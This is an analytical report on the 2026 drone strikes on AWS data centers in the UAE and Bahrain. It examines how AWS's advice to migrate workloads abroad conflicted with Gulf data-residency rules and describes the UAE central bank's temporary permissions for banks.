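# Gulf data-residency rules and Amazon's advice to move workloads abroad after the 2026 Iranian strikes

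## The strikes, Amazon's advice and the conflict with residency rules

On 1 and 2 March 2026, in the opening days of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The centers belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Its customers, such as banks and ministries, rent its machines to run their programs and keep their records over a network, instead of buying and housing their own. Within two days of the first strike, AWS was urging customers in both countries to move their workloads (their programs and the data these need) to other parts of the world.

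Many of those customers were not free to move their workloads abroad. A data-residency rule is a legal or supervisory requirement that certain data stay inside the country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the network-mapping firm TeleGeography, noted that local government agencies, financial institutions and healthcare providers work under strict residency rules, yet Amazon had just advised them to leave. States adopt these rules largely to keep important data under their own control, but in March 2026 the strikes endangered the data kept inside the country.

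### What a cloud region guards against

AWS sells its services by region, a geographic area in which it runs several data centers. It calls its UAE region ME-CENTRAL-1 and its Bahrain region ME-SOUTH-1. Each region is made up of availability zones, and each zone has one or more data centers and its own power and networking. Zones are far enough apart that one accident should not reach two of them, but close enough that a program can use several at once without much delay. According to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026), AWS had one data center in Dubai and two in Abu Dhabi.

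A customer can keep everything in one zone, which is cheap, or spread copies over two or three. Some services spread copies automatically. Amazon S3, which many customers use to store files and backups, can keep working after losing any one zone completely, as AWS (2026) explained on its status page while the UAE region was failing.

Suppose that each zone has a one in a hundred chance of a ruinous fire in a given year. If fires in different zones are independent, the chance that two particular zones both burn that year is one in ten thousand, and the chance that they burn in the same week is much smaller. The protection this design offers depends on that independence. An attacker who has decided to hit one company's buildings picks the second target for the same reason as the first. Once the first zone is down, the one in a hundred figure no longer applies to the second, and nobody can say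 what the odds are.

Besides spreading a system over several zones, a customer can keep backups, which are copies made at intervals and stored apart from the live system. Failover means switching users from a failed system to a standby one. Engineers judge such arrangements by the recovery point, which is how much recent data an organization can tolerate losing, measured in time, and the recovery time, which is how long it can tolerate being down. A clinic that copies its records every midnight and loses its machines at 16:30 has lost sixteen and a half hours of entries. If it then needs two days to rent new machines, load the copy and reconnect its staff, it has missed a recovery time of four hours, even if the copy was good. A standby system in the next zone, with a continuous feed from the live one, can bring both data loss and downtime close to zero. A standby in a distant region usually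 lags a little and costs more, and the rules may not allow a regulated customer to keep a copy there.

A war can also disable a backup region in a neighbouring country. On 2 March AWS posted its first notice of trouble in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC, and three minutes later it posted a notice of fresh trouble in the UAE. Kong is a company whose software manages traffic between other companies' programs. Its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), records a move that day from the UAE to the two Bahraini zones that still worked. Almost everything was running again by the next morning. Errors returned on 23 March, and on 2 April Kong declared an outage of unknown length and pointed customers to Europe, Australia, India and the United States. Its engineers had done well by the usual standards of the industry, since they had a second region and reached it within about a day,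 but the same war affected both regions.

### From the first strike to the claim of 21 July

AWS runs its status page on Pacific time, which has misled some later accounts. It put the first strike at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific on 1 March, which MEED correctly converted to 16:30 in the UAE. Versions that have the drones arriving before dawn have read Seattle's clock as Dubai's. (AWS was not quite consistent itself: a later update has the zone losing power at about 4:00.)

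Amazon's account of the cause changed over the next day and a half. About twenty minutes after the strike, AWS reported only "issues", and its next notices described a "localized power issue". About five hours after the strike, AWS wrote that "objects" had struck the data center and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power, including the generators. 404 Media, which was reporting Iranian missile and drone strikes around Dubai, asked Amazon whether an attack had caused the outage. Amazon did not confirm this and referred the reporters to the status page.

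The second UAE zone failed on the morning of 2 March. With two of the three zones impaired, customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and S3, which had run normally after the loss of the first zone, began to fail. In Bahrain, one of three zones had lost power. AWS wrote at 00:19 UTC on 3 March, nearly thirty-six hours after the first hit, that drones were responsible. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) noted that this was the first time the company had said so. AWS said drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE, and one had come down close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. It reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

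AWS's status updates refer to "drone strikes" and "the ongoing conflict" but do not name Iran. The attribution to Iran comes from press reports, such as Fortune (2026). It is an inference from the circumstances, but there is little reason to doubt it, since Iran was firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states that week.

On the afternoon of 3 March (UTC), AWS announced that it would send further updates directly to affected customers through a private dashboard. It then did not update its public status page for eight weeks. The evidence for the rest of March and April consists of Amazon's statements to the press and the logs that AWS customers kept for their own customers, which sometimes conflict.

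The National, a UAE newspaper, reported that Amazon had blamed drone activity for the disruption in Bahrain on 23 March, but it quoted Amazon as saying only that the region "has been disrupted as a result of the ongoing conflict". Amazon published the same words on its own site, without mentioning drones or describing any damage. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) found no new event on the status page the next day and no confirmation of a new strike. However, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), from the networking company Alkira, reported problems in a second Bahraini zone while the first was still out.

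The press reported a further strike on 1 April, but AWS's status page has no entry for it. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the log of a large database company, dates the decline more precisely. On 26 March MongoDB warned that its customers' databases in Bahrain could not be modified and might not work normally. By the afternoon of 1 April it described them as not operational, with no way to recover data held only there. Months later, AWS dated the loss of the second Bahraini zone to April. The zone probably began to fail on 23 March and became unusable about a week later, but AWS has published nothing that establishes whether one strike or two did the damage.

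On 30 April, AWS posted a new notice on its public page. It said the UAE region could not "reliably support customer applications", although some workloads still ran, and the Bahrain region was unavailable. It had suspended billing in both and expected repairs to take several months. The notice shows that the Bahrain incident was still unresolved, although *Multiple services* (2026), from Pingoru, a service that copies other companies' status pages, lists it as resolved on 21 April. Tanna, reporting for Reuters, asked whether drones had hit the buildings or only landed near them, and got no immediate reply. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) gives two figures that do not appear in AWS's notices: a wait of nearly half a year and, from what it called internal reporting, the loss of 14 racks of servers at one site.

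Iran claimed another strike on 21 July. The April ceasefire had not lasted, as MEED later noted, so a new attack would have been no surprise. But AWS posted nothing on either region's public page between 30 April and mid-September, so its updates are not evidence for or against the claim. AWS said in mid-September that some of the data was permanently lost, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported. In mid-November, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, a copy of AWS's feed, still showed a major outage in both countries.

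### Where Amazon told its customers to go

AWS strengthened its advice in steps, each time asking more of customers under a residency rule. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) preserves the UAE updates with their timestamps.

In the first hours on 1 March, AWS told customers to use the other zones in the UAE, which no residency rule prevents. By mid-afternoon UTC it was suggesting replacement machines in another zone "or an alternate region", and in the evening it recommended other regions "for customers that can". AWS did not explain whether "can" meant technically able or legally allowed. After the second zone failed, AWS told customers on the afternoon of 2 March to carry out their disaster-recovery plans and restore from remote backups into other regions, "ideally in Europe". Ten hours later it no longer preferred Europe. It advised customers who wanted guidance to choose among regions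 in Europe, Asia Pacific or the United States "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements" (latency is the delay that distance adds to each exchange between a user and a machine). The same update recommended that customers "consider" acting and "potentially" migrate. By the next morning AWS was strongly recommending that they migrate now.

Amazon's wording about data residency reads like a reminder to comply, which is useful to a company that can choose among foreign regions. A retailer whose rules favor Frankfurt over Virginia, for example, should choose Frankfurt. The reminder doesn't help a customer that must keep its data in the UAE, because every region on Amazon's list is outside the country and AWS had no second region there.

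AWS's caution was partly justified. A cloud provider does not generally know which of a customer's files are patient records, and it has no authority to tell a bank what the bank's supervisor will accept. Wrongly assuring customers that evacuation was lawful would have been worse than saying nothing. Still, AWS left each customer to resolve the legal question as well as the technical one in the middle of an outage. Some customers passed the legal question on to their own clients. MongoDB gave its clients the same list of destinations as AWS, later widening the United States to North America, and repeated AWS's wording about latency and residency. A hospital renting a database from MongoDB, which rented machines from AWS, therefore had to resolve the legal question alone, even though it had no direct contract with AWS.

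The qualification about residency also faded from Amazon's public statements. *Major Service Disruption* (2026), a log by the data-privacy company Securiti, reproduces the notices that AWS sent privately to customers in the first week, which still included it. Amazon's statement of 24 March asked customers to "continue to migrate to other locations", and the notices of 30 April told them to move what they could reach and restore the rest from remote backups. Neither mentioned residency. Nothing suggests that the law had changed in between, or that AWS thought it had.

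AWS was telling customers to recover from "remote backups", meaning copies stored in other regions. Customers who had fully complied with a strict residency rule had no such copies, and would have had to break the rule before the war began to be able to follow the advice. Copying the data out after the strikes was difficult. On 3 March customers in the UAE could store new files in S3 and read them back, but requests for files from before the strikes often failed, and AWS warned that a full recovery depended on repairing the buildings. In the notices that Securiti reproduced on 4 and 6 March, AWS acknowledged that its own tools for copying the data, including AWS Backup, were impaired.

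Permission to export data would have done the most good before the disruption spread, and customers in Bahrain had much longer to get it than those in the UAE. In the UAE, about seventeen hours passed between the first strike and the first notice of the trouble that took down the second zone. S3 still worked during that time, so customers could have copied their files out. In Bahrain, AWS was already encouraging customers to copy critical data to another region early on 3 March, when two of the three zones were sound. The next serious disruption there came twenty days later, so an institution that needed permission had almost three weeks to get it.

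### Four kinds of residency rule

Some residency rules require data to stay in the country, but others are more permissive. What a customer could lawfully have done on 2 March therefore depended on which rules applied.

1. *An outright ban on storage abroad.* The data must stay in the country and the text provides no way out. After a strike the customer can look for undamaged machines at home, perhaps with another provider, or it can wait for the state to change or suspend the rule. It cannot lawfully follow AWS's advice.
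2. *A ban with exceptions.* The data must stay unless a listed case applies, such as the consent of the person concerned or the treatment of a patient in another country. Much then depends on drafting. An exception written for sending one patient's file to a foreign surgeon may not stretch to moving the whole hospital's database to Ireland because the building is on fire.
3. *A requirement of prior approval.* Storage abroad is lawful once the regulator has agreed to it. The agreement often takes the form of a no-objection certificate, a written permission for one particular firm to do something that otherwise needs approval.
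4. *A condition on transfers.* The data may leave if the customer meets certain terms, for example a destination with comparable privacy law, or a contract that binds whoever receives the data. Nobody has to sign anything first. The customer judges for itself whether it has met the terms and bears the consequences if it has judged wrongly.

Rules that require prior approval are the hardest to reconcile with disaster recovery, because the regulator's response time becomes part of the customer's recovery time. A bank that must be running again within four hours cannot rely on moving to a foreign region if its supervisor takes two weeks to answer a request. The first strike came on a Sunday afternoon, when government offices in the UAE are ordinarily closed. A bank can avoid the delay by obtaining approval in peacetime and keeping the foreign copy ready. A supervisor can also avoid it by giving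 permission to a whole class of firms at once, and the UAE's central bank reportedly issued temporary permissions during the crisis.

An outright ban is the harshest of the four for a customer in the middle of an outage, but it is clear, and a government that wants to lift it knows exactly what to lift. When a rule has exceptions and conditions, lawyers can still be disagreeing about what it allows when the machines fail. A cautious institution may then read the same text as a ban, while a bold one acts as if there were no rule.

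Few institutions fall under only one kind of rule. A bank may hold payment records that need approval to leave the country, staff files that can leave under certain conditions, and ministry data that cannot leave at all. Rules also differ in what they count as leaving. One may cover the live system but not backups, while another may forbid any copy abroad, even an encrypted one whose key stays in the country. Referring to "the Gulf's residency rules" in general therefore doesn't explain what any one customer did. The useful questions for each group are what its rule required, what it did with its data, and whether its regulator changed, suspended or waived anything.

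The last of these questions is the hardest to answer. AWS posted its advice publicly, but a supervisor can exempt a single bank from a rule by letter or telephone without publishing anything. The absence of a published waiver is therefore weak evidence that no bank received one. If a bank came back online using servers abroad, that is only slightly better evidence that it had asked for a waiver.

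## UAE banks and the central bank's temporary permissions

When the first drone struck on 1 March 2026, UAE banks were already required to keep their main records inside the country and to get permission from the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) before sharing a customer's details with anyone abroad. By 10 March, the press was reporting that the CBUAE had begun letting banks move some data out of the country. The CBUAE supervises banks, insurers and payment firms everywhere in the UAE except the financial free zones, which have their own regulators and rules.

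### The rule in force on 1 March

The main rule is in the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE)'s outsourcing regulation for banks, Circular 14 of 2021. The regulation defines outsourcing as any agreement with another party, at home or abroad, to do on a continuing basis something the bank could do for itself, which includes renting a cloud provider's machines. The full text, in the CBUAE's *Other Regulations*, gave banks until 31 December 2023 to bring older contracts into line, so no bank had a grace period left when the war began.

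The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2021) covers outsourcing abroad. Its first paragraph requires a bank to keep its "Master System of Record" in the UAE at all times. The term covers all the data a bank needs for its core activities, such as serving customers and managing risk. It includes all confidential data, meaning data about a customer who can be identified from it. The paragraph has no exception for a bank incorporated in the UAE, even in an emergency.

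The third paragraph covers copies abroad. A bank may share confidential data outside the UAE only with the central bank's approval and the customer's prior written consent. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that foreign legal proceedings may give others access to the data. Suppose a bank keeps its ledger in Abu Dhabi and, with these permissions, sends a nightly copy to Frankfurt. If the building in Abu Dhabi burns down and the bank starts to run from Frankfurt, it still has permission for the copy, but it no longer keeps a master record in the UAE, and nothing in the regulation provides for that.

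With the central bank's approval, the UAE branch of a foreign bank may keep only a copy of its master record in the country, provided it updates the copy at least daily. The Dubai branch of a London bank can then run its live system in Britain, and if drones destroy its machines in Dubai, it loses only the copy. The rule therefore left local banks more exposed to an attack on the UAE than their foreign competitors, because they could lose the original.

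Article 6 also restricts the choice of country. A bank may not share confidential data with a provider in a country that cannot protect the data as well as the UAE would, or store it where secrecy laws would prevent supervisors from accessing it. It must consider whether political or economic change might stop a foreign provider from doing its job, and whether the provider's country has poor infrastructure. These warnings suggest that the drafters expected trouble to come from outside the UAE, though they are natural in an article about foreign contracts.

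A bank needs a separate permission to outsource a material activity, one whose disruption could seriously affect its operations or its control of risk. Under Article 8 it must first obtain the central bank's non-objection, whether the provider is in the next street or in Europe. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Outsourcing Standards for Banks* (2021) lists what the bank must file:

- a description of the activity and an overview of closely related contracts;
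- summaries of how the bank assessed the activity's importance, the risks and the provider;
- the agreement of its internal audit and compliance departments;
- evidence that its board, or a board committee, has approved the plan;
- confirmation that it complies with the outsourcing regulation.

The central bank then either grants the non-objection or asks for more information. The standards set no deadline for its answer and advise banks to discuss their plans early to avoid delays. A local bank that proposed moving its master record abroad would struggle with the last item on the list, because Article 6 forbids the move.

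The consumer protection standards of the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) apply to every institution it licenses, including insurers and payment firms as well as banks. Paragraph 6.1.6.3 of the CBUAE's *Consumer Data Protection* requires them to "hold and store all Consumer and transaction Data within the UAE". They must also keep a secure backup in "a separate location", but the paragraph does not specify a country. Read strictly, "all" data includes backups, so they must stay in the UAE too. A looser reading is that an institution that keeps a full set of data in the UAE may store the backup abroad if it gets the approvals required by Article 6. The National's *Tiny Iran war relief vs huge Covid aid reflects limited economic impact* (2026) described storing the backup in the UAE as ideal, which fits the looser reading, although the standard does not use that word.

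Firms dealing in payment tokens, which are digital tokens backed by ordinary money, have a more flexible rule. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (30): Protection of Payment and Personal Data* (2024) requires them to store personal data in the UAE "unless otherwise approved by the Central Bank". The existing rule therefore allows the central bank to let such a firm move all of this data abroad, including the originals. The 2021 regulation gives the central bank no equivalent power over a local bank's master record.

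If a bank breaks the outsourcing regulation, Article 11 allows the central bank to fine it, replace its managers or directors, appoint interim management, bar individuals from the banking sector or order the bank to end a contract. The article sets no scale of fines and leaves supervisory action to the central bank's judgment. A regulator with this discretion can tell a bank in advance that it will not object to something the regulation prohibits, which loosens the rule in practice without amending it.

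In its compliance guidance for UAE financial institutions, AWS tells banks to obtain a non-objection before outsourcing any material activity, and says they should consult the CBUAE before moving such an activity or confidential data offshore. On its status page on 2 March, AWS shortened this to "data residency requirements".

### The outages and their uncertain cause

On Monday 2 March, the day the second AWS zone in the UAE failed, customers of at least four UAE banks lost access to some services. Khan (2026) reported in *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted* that customers could not use phone banking at Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic, or digital services at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB). First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, posted a notice in its app about "intermittent service disruption". Emirates NBD warned of temporary delays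 in phone and WhatsApp banking.

ADCB had the longest documented outage. In a statement on 4 March, ADCB (2026) said its retail mobile app and customer contact center had been down for approximately 48 hours. It said that branches, cash machines, cards, web-based banking and corporate services had kept working, and that customers' data had never been at risk. Some minor app features were still missing that day, and the contact center was not yet back to full capacity.

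None of the four banks publicly blamed AWS. ADCB attributed its trouble to a "region-wide IT disruption". On the day the app came back, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (Khan, 2026) reported that the bank had given no cause and that any connection with the fire at the AWS data center was unclear. Almost six months later, *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (The National, 2026) still described the link as unclear.

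EnterpriseAM's *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* was less careful. It told readers who had had trouble getting into their bank accounts that the war and the data-center outages were probably to blame, and cited ADCB's statement. EnterpriseAM knew that AWS hosted its own website in the UAE, because the site had gone down for more than a day, but it did not know whether AWS hosted ADCB's systems there.

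There is still fairly good circumstantial evidence that Amazon's outage disrupted ADCB. The bank's app went down at about the time the second zone failed. ADCB called the problem "region-wide", which suggests a cause outside the bank. Its chief executive, Ala'a Eraiqat, spoke of preparing for "unlikely extreme situations like this", which is an unlikely way to describe a software bug. The app failed while web banking kept working, which would fit if the bank ran the app on rented machines and web banking elsewhere.

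A fault in the app's own servers, wherever they were, or a network problem could also produce the same pattern. ADCB's app failed again in the summer, and nobody attributed that failure to a drone. In a statement on 6 July, ADCB (2026) described a week of intermittent "technology-related" trouble that lasted a few hours on each affected day. A link between ADCB's March failure and AWS is therefore likely but unproven. For First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic, there is little evidence of a link beyond the date.

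The CBUAE could probably settle the question. Every bank must keep a register of its outsourcing contracts that names each provider and records whether the contract involves confidential data, and must give it to the central bank on request. A bank must also notify the central bank immediately of any development in an outsourced material activity that is likely to affect the bank significantly. If AWS's failure took down a bank's app, the central bank should have heard about it that week, but it has not published what banks reported.

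The central bank's public statements were reassuring. On 5 March its governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, said that banks, financial institutions and insurers were operating normally and serving customers "without disruption nationwide". According to the Central Bank of the UAE's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026), the country's banking and payment systems "continue to operate with full efficiency and stability". In *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*, Nagraj reported the governor's remarks alongside that week's outages.

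"Without disruption" was false as a description of the week, though it may have been nearly true on 5 March, since ADCB had restored its app the day before. Balama emphasized solvency and the payment system, and the banks' own statements do not contradict him on those points. ADCB's cards and transfers worked throughout. But his statement did not mention data centers, outages or the storage of data abroad, and it gave no sign that banks were about to receive permission to move data out of the country, or perhaps already had it.

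### What the central bank allowed

The first dated account of that permission is Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes*, published on 10 March 2026. Citing the trade magazine The Banker, Semafor reported that the CBUAE had issued short-term no-objection certificates allowing banks to move some data offshore. It added that no other Gulf state had loosened its rules in a similar way. Despite its headline, the article establishes only that the regulator allowed the move, and it does not name a bank that made it.

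Unlock Blockchain, a news site that covers digital assets, published a fuller account from unnamed bank executives. They said the CBUAE was letting banks apply, case by case, to host disaster-recovery systems outside the UAE, but had not specified a preferred country or permanently changed its policy. Executives at two banks said that institutions had previously asked to rely on recovery sites abroad as a precaution, even if the strikes had not affected their own systems. It is unclear whether "previously" means before the war or only before the approvals. If it means before the war, the central bank had already heard the argument for foreign recovery sites when the drone strikes began.

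Abdul Aziz Al Ghurair, who chairs both the UAE Banks Federation, the banks' trade body, and Mashreq, a large Dubai bank, confirmed the permission on the record on 13 May. "They gave us relief to store some of the data outside," he told reporters, according to The National. The temporary relief, "triggered" by the damage to the data centers, let banks transfer data out of the UAE and bring it back, under weekly monitoring. Al Ghurair does not speak for the regulator, but a named bank chairman's account of what the banks' own supervisor had allowed is much better evidence than an anonymous executive's.

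Gokulan (2026), in *UAE banks did not seek Covid-style bailout during war, says banking chief*, reported from the same briefing that the central bank "only relaxed some technical banking ratios". This does not contradict the earlier report, because the officials were explaining why banks had needed no large financial support, not where banks could keep data.

The accounts agree that the permission was temporary and partial, but they differ on how it worked. Semafor reported that the central bank sent certificates to banks, which suggests it acted on its own initiative. Unlock Blockchain's executives described banks making requests and waiting for an answer. Al Ghurair spoke of relief for "us", as if the whole sector had it. These accounts could all be true if the central bank signalled that it would consider requests, then answered each bank separately. That is probably what happened, since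 a no-objection certificate goes to one institution at a time. If so, a bank in trouble had to wait for an answer before it could start copying its data.

The reports also differ on what could go abroad. Under the 2021 regulation the central bank could approve a standby copy abroad, but a local bank that ran its live system there and kept no master record at home would have needed more than that approval. Unlock Blockchain wrote that banks wanted to "activate" foreign recovery environments when necessary, which suggests that the CBUAE was prepared to allow this. Semafor and Al Ghurair mentioned only "some" data, and Startmag's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* referred just as vaguely to certain cloud operations.

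None of the accounts mentions customer consent. Article 6 requires the customer's written agreement as well as the central bank's approval, and a certificate from the central bank provides only the approval. When the regulation was new, Simmons & Simmons asked in *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE* what form of consent would be sufficient. ADCB alone had 1.9 million customers registered for digital banking at the end of 2025, and no bank could collect that many signatures during an outage. The public record does not show whether the banks already had consent in their account terms, the central bank waived the requirement, or everyone agreed not to raise it.

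It is also not known how many certificates the central bank issued, which banks received them, which countries the data went to, or when the first certificate took effect. ADCB thanked the CBUAE for its "continued guidance and support" in its 4 March statement. That could refer to an early permission to move data, but companies also thank their regulators as a courtesy, and ADCB did not say where it had restored its app.

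It is unclear how long the relief lasted, because the CBUAE is not known to have announced an extension or an end to the permissions. In May, Al Ghurair spoke of the relief as still in operation, so either the "short-term" certificates ran for two months or the central bank renewed them or issued new ones. (The June review that Al Ghurair mentioned at the same briefing concerned repayment relief for borrowers, not the data permissions.) By late August, The National was describing the relief in the past tense and the duty to keep data in the country in the present tense. The permissions may have lapsed by then, or the article may only have been describing what happened in March.

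### Whether banks could lawfully leave

TeleGeography and the commentator Mahmoud Abuwasel concluded from the residency rules that regulated customers could not lawfully follow Amazon's advice. For UAE banks this was nearly true on 2 March, but they overlooked the permissions already in the rulebook, and within about ten days their conclusion was out of date.

What the 2021 regulation allowed depended on the kind of bank and on what it wanted to do:

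| What the bank wanted to do | What it needed under the 2021 regulation |
|---|---|
| Move a material system to another provider inside the UAE | The CBUAE's non-objection |
| Keep a copy of customer data abroad, with the master record still in the UAE | The CBUAE's approval and each customer's written consent |
| Run from abroad with no master record left in the UAE (local bank) | No permission available in the text |
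| Run from abroad with a copy in the UAE updated daily (branch of a foreign bank) | The CBUAE's approval, and customers' consent to sharing their data |

The claim holds best for a local bank that had lost its master record in the UAE and had no prior arrangement with the regulator. Such a bank could not lawfully run its core systems from Frankfurt that Monday. The claim is wrong for a bank that had obtained approval for a foreign copy in peacetime and needed it only to rebuild its systems at home, and for a foreign bank's branch whose live system was already abroad. It is unknown how many banks in the UAE were in either of these two positions. Semafor noted that international banks often complain about having to duplicate their data storage in several Gulf states, which suggests that the exception for branches had not spared them much of that duplication.

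A bank that left AWS for an undamaged competitor in Dubai would have complied with the residency rule, but it would still have needed the CBUAE's non-objection to outsource a material activity to a new supplier. A bank that had not prepared a second supplier in advance therefore had to wait for the CBUAE whether it moved its workloads abroad or within the UAE.

Once the central bank began issuing certificates, a local bank could ask to move its systems abroad and expect the request to be considered. The legal claim no longer described the banks' position, but moving was still hard. "It takes time," Al Ghurair said in May, listing the storage, third-party contract, facility and servers that a bank needs abroad. A bank that wanted all this overnight would pay more. Renting machines from a cloud provider, which already has the building and servers, avoids some of that work, but the bank must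 still copy its data out and get its systems running in the new location. AWS's own copying tools were impaired in the first week of March.

A certificate was most useful to banks that were already partly prepared, with a half-built recovery site abroad or a foreign parent company that had spare server capacity. A bank with all its systems in the UAE and no contract elsewhere could only begin a project that might take months when permission came on 10 March. Even in May, Al Ghurair described banks' use of the relief cautiously, saying it had become possible "to explore hosting a lot of stuff outside". It does not sound as if a large part of the banking system had moved.

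Banks stayed open under the strict data-residency rule, at least in the first week. ADCB's customers could still withdraw cash, pay by card and use the website, and the bank restored its app after two days, before anyone had reported a permission to move workloads abroad. If ADCB restored the app on machines inside the UAE, at least one large bank recovered while following the ordinary rule.

### Whether the rule changed

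The central bank suspended part of its rule for some banks, but the duty to store data in the UAE remained in its rulebook. Banks needed individual permission to depart from that duty, and the central bank checked every week how they had used the permission. Unlock Blockchain's executives said in March that the policy had not changed permanently, and nothing published since contradicts them.

The resilience package that the central bank approved for financial institutions in mid-March supports the same conclusion. MEED's *UAE Central Bank launches resilience package* reported that banks could draw on up to 30% of the reserves they must hold at the central bank and borrow from it in dirhams and dollars. The package also relaxed the ratios that set how much ready cash and stable funding a bank needs, and released two capital buffers, the extra shareholders' money that banks build up for bad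 times. Hadef & Partners' *UAE Central Bank announces proactive Financial Institution Resilience Package* also described the package's five pillars in terms of liquidity and funding.

Neither account mentions data location. This is only moderate evidence that the central bank gave no relief on it, because, as Paul Hastings' *The Steady Hand of Support* pointed out, the bank had not yet published the details of each pillar. A package meant to keep credit flowing would also have been an odd place for a clause on backups. Still, the package was the natural occasion for the central bank to announce any relief it wanted to publicize, and it did not mention data location.

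By early May the central bank had published how many borrowers had received deferrals and other concessions (60,559 individuals, 4,335 small and medium-sized enterprises and 485 companies), but it has published no figure for the data permissions. It may have had a good reason. A list of banks and their foreign recovery sites would be useful to an attacker, and a public statement that banks were sending customers' records abroad might have alarmed depositors in the second week of a war. But publishing only the number of certificates would have carried much less risk.

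In April the central bank also banned messaging apps, and one reason it gave was that they stored data across borders. Emirates NBD and ADCB had both offered banking over WhatsApp during the March outages. The ban suggests that the CBUAE had not decided a month earlier that foreign storage was acceptable in general. The ban and the temporary permissions are consistent if the CBUAE wanted to decide for itself which data left the country. Under the certificates a bank named its plan and reported back, whereas a chat on a foreign company's app left the country without anyone asking the regulator. Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud* describes a central bank plan with the same aim, a sovereign financial cloud on which banks would run under its supervision.

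A new rule on operational risk came into force on 14 September. It requires each institution to identify its critical operations, such as payments and access to accounts, and set the longest interruption it can tolerate for each. *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks* (Rasheed, 2026) explains that an institution stays responsible for continuity even when it has outsourced the work to a cloud company. The rule was not a response to the strikes, though Pinsent Masons suggested that the Middle East conflict may have driven regulators' growing attention to such matters.

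The dates do not fit that explanation for the rule itself. According to Hadef & Partners' *UAE Central Bank Law* (2026), the CBUAE issued it in February. Eye of Riyadh (2026) reported on 19 February, nine days before the war began, that the central bank had recently developed an updated regulation on operational risk. The war may have influenced how firmly the regulator presented the rule afterwards. According to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026), the notice communicating the rule to institutions is dated 24 July, by which time every bank in the country had a recent example of the kind of risk it addresses.

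The new regulation makes the old residency rule a bigger problem for banks. A bank's board must now commit to a maximum interruption for payments or account access, and the bank must be able to show that it can meet that limit. If its systems and backups are all in one small country, an attack on that country's data centers could make it miss any limit. Rasheed's account of the regulation mentions no change to where banks must keep their data.

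## Bahrain's government services and banks

Banks in Bahrain were freer to move workloads abroad than banks in the UAE. Since 2022 the Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB), the country's single financial regulator, has let them rent cloud servers abroad and report it afterwards. Government bodies had more difficulty. They had spent years moving their systems to the cloud, with AWS as a leading supplier. After the Bahrain region failed again in late March 2026, at least one ministry's online services were unavailable for almost three weeks.

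### The cloud-first policy

Under its 2017 Cloud First Policy, Bahrain told government bodies to prefer renting computing from cloud providers to running servers on their own premises. AWS opened its Bahrain region two years later. *Bahrain's cloud-first success story*, a post on AWS's website, gives the fullest account of the results. Khalid Al Mutawah, a deputy chief executive of the Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA), which runs the government's digital services, wrote it with Liam Maxwell, AWS's director of government transformation. Because they represented the customer and the supplier, neither had much reason to dwell on the risks.

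They reported that 72 government bodies had moved to the cloud, along with 1,385 government services and 570 e-services. Their examples included the value-added tax system, the justice ministry's case files, smart utility meters and an online learning platform for more than 140,000 students. Citizens could renew identity cards, passports and driving licences without visiting an office.

The post is also the source of the claim, which spread during the war, that "more than 85 percent" of the government's workload was in the cloud. AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) quoted the figure at the end of its report on the outage. Al Mutawah and Maxwell did not write that this workload was running in the region that had failed, though a reader of the AFP report could easily conclude that it was. "The cloud" covers every provider, and two of their own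 examples use databases from SAP and Oracle, which may or may not run on Amazon's machines. They also did not explain what they had counted. The share of the government's programs in the cloud could differ greatly from the share of its stored data, and neither figure would show how much was in Bahrain and how much in Ireland or Virginia.

Amazon's share was still probably large. In June 2023 the iGA extended its government-wide contract with AWS (*iGA Renews the Enterprise Agreement with Amazon Web Service (AWS)*, 2023) and hired Computer World, an AWS partner, to provide the services to government bodies. According to Al Mutawah's biography, the government's cloud migration, central data store and biometric identity project all used AWS. In December 2025 the Information & eGovernment Authority (2025) welcomed AWS's plan to offer Bedrock, its generative AI service, in Bahrain, and expected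 public bodies to benefit. The government would have had less reason to care if it had kept little in the local region. A substantial part of its systems was therefore very likely in the Bahrain region, but nobody has published a number.

Al Mutawah and Maxwell also wrote that operating costs had fallen by up to 80 percent, "particularly for things like disaster recovery and backup systems". That could mean that ministries got the same protection for less money, or that a ministry that once had its own second site now kept its copies in a neighboring availability zone. They did not say where the backups were. They also credited the cloud with saving about 82 million tons of carbon dioxide in under three years, which is implausible for the computers of a country with fewer than two million people and is probably a mistake in the units.

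Maxwell's biography mentions a 2022–2024 project that kept Ukraine's government services running by moving them to the cloud, so AWS had recent experience of helping a government at war. Bahrain had already moved to the cloud, and its equivalent precaution would have been a second set of systems in another country. Neither AWS nor the iGA has disclosed whether Bahrain had one.

### The outage of October 2025

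Trouble abroad had already disrupted some of Bahrain's government systems once. *iGA Addresses Global Cloud Outage* (2025), a notice from the Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) dated 23 October 2025, reported that a worldwide disruption of cloud infrastructure had caused technical problems in a few government systems, websites and applications. A second notice dated the same day (Information & eGovernment Authority, 2025) reported that everything was working again.

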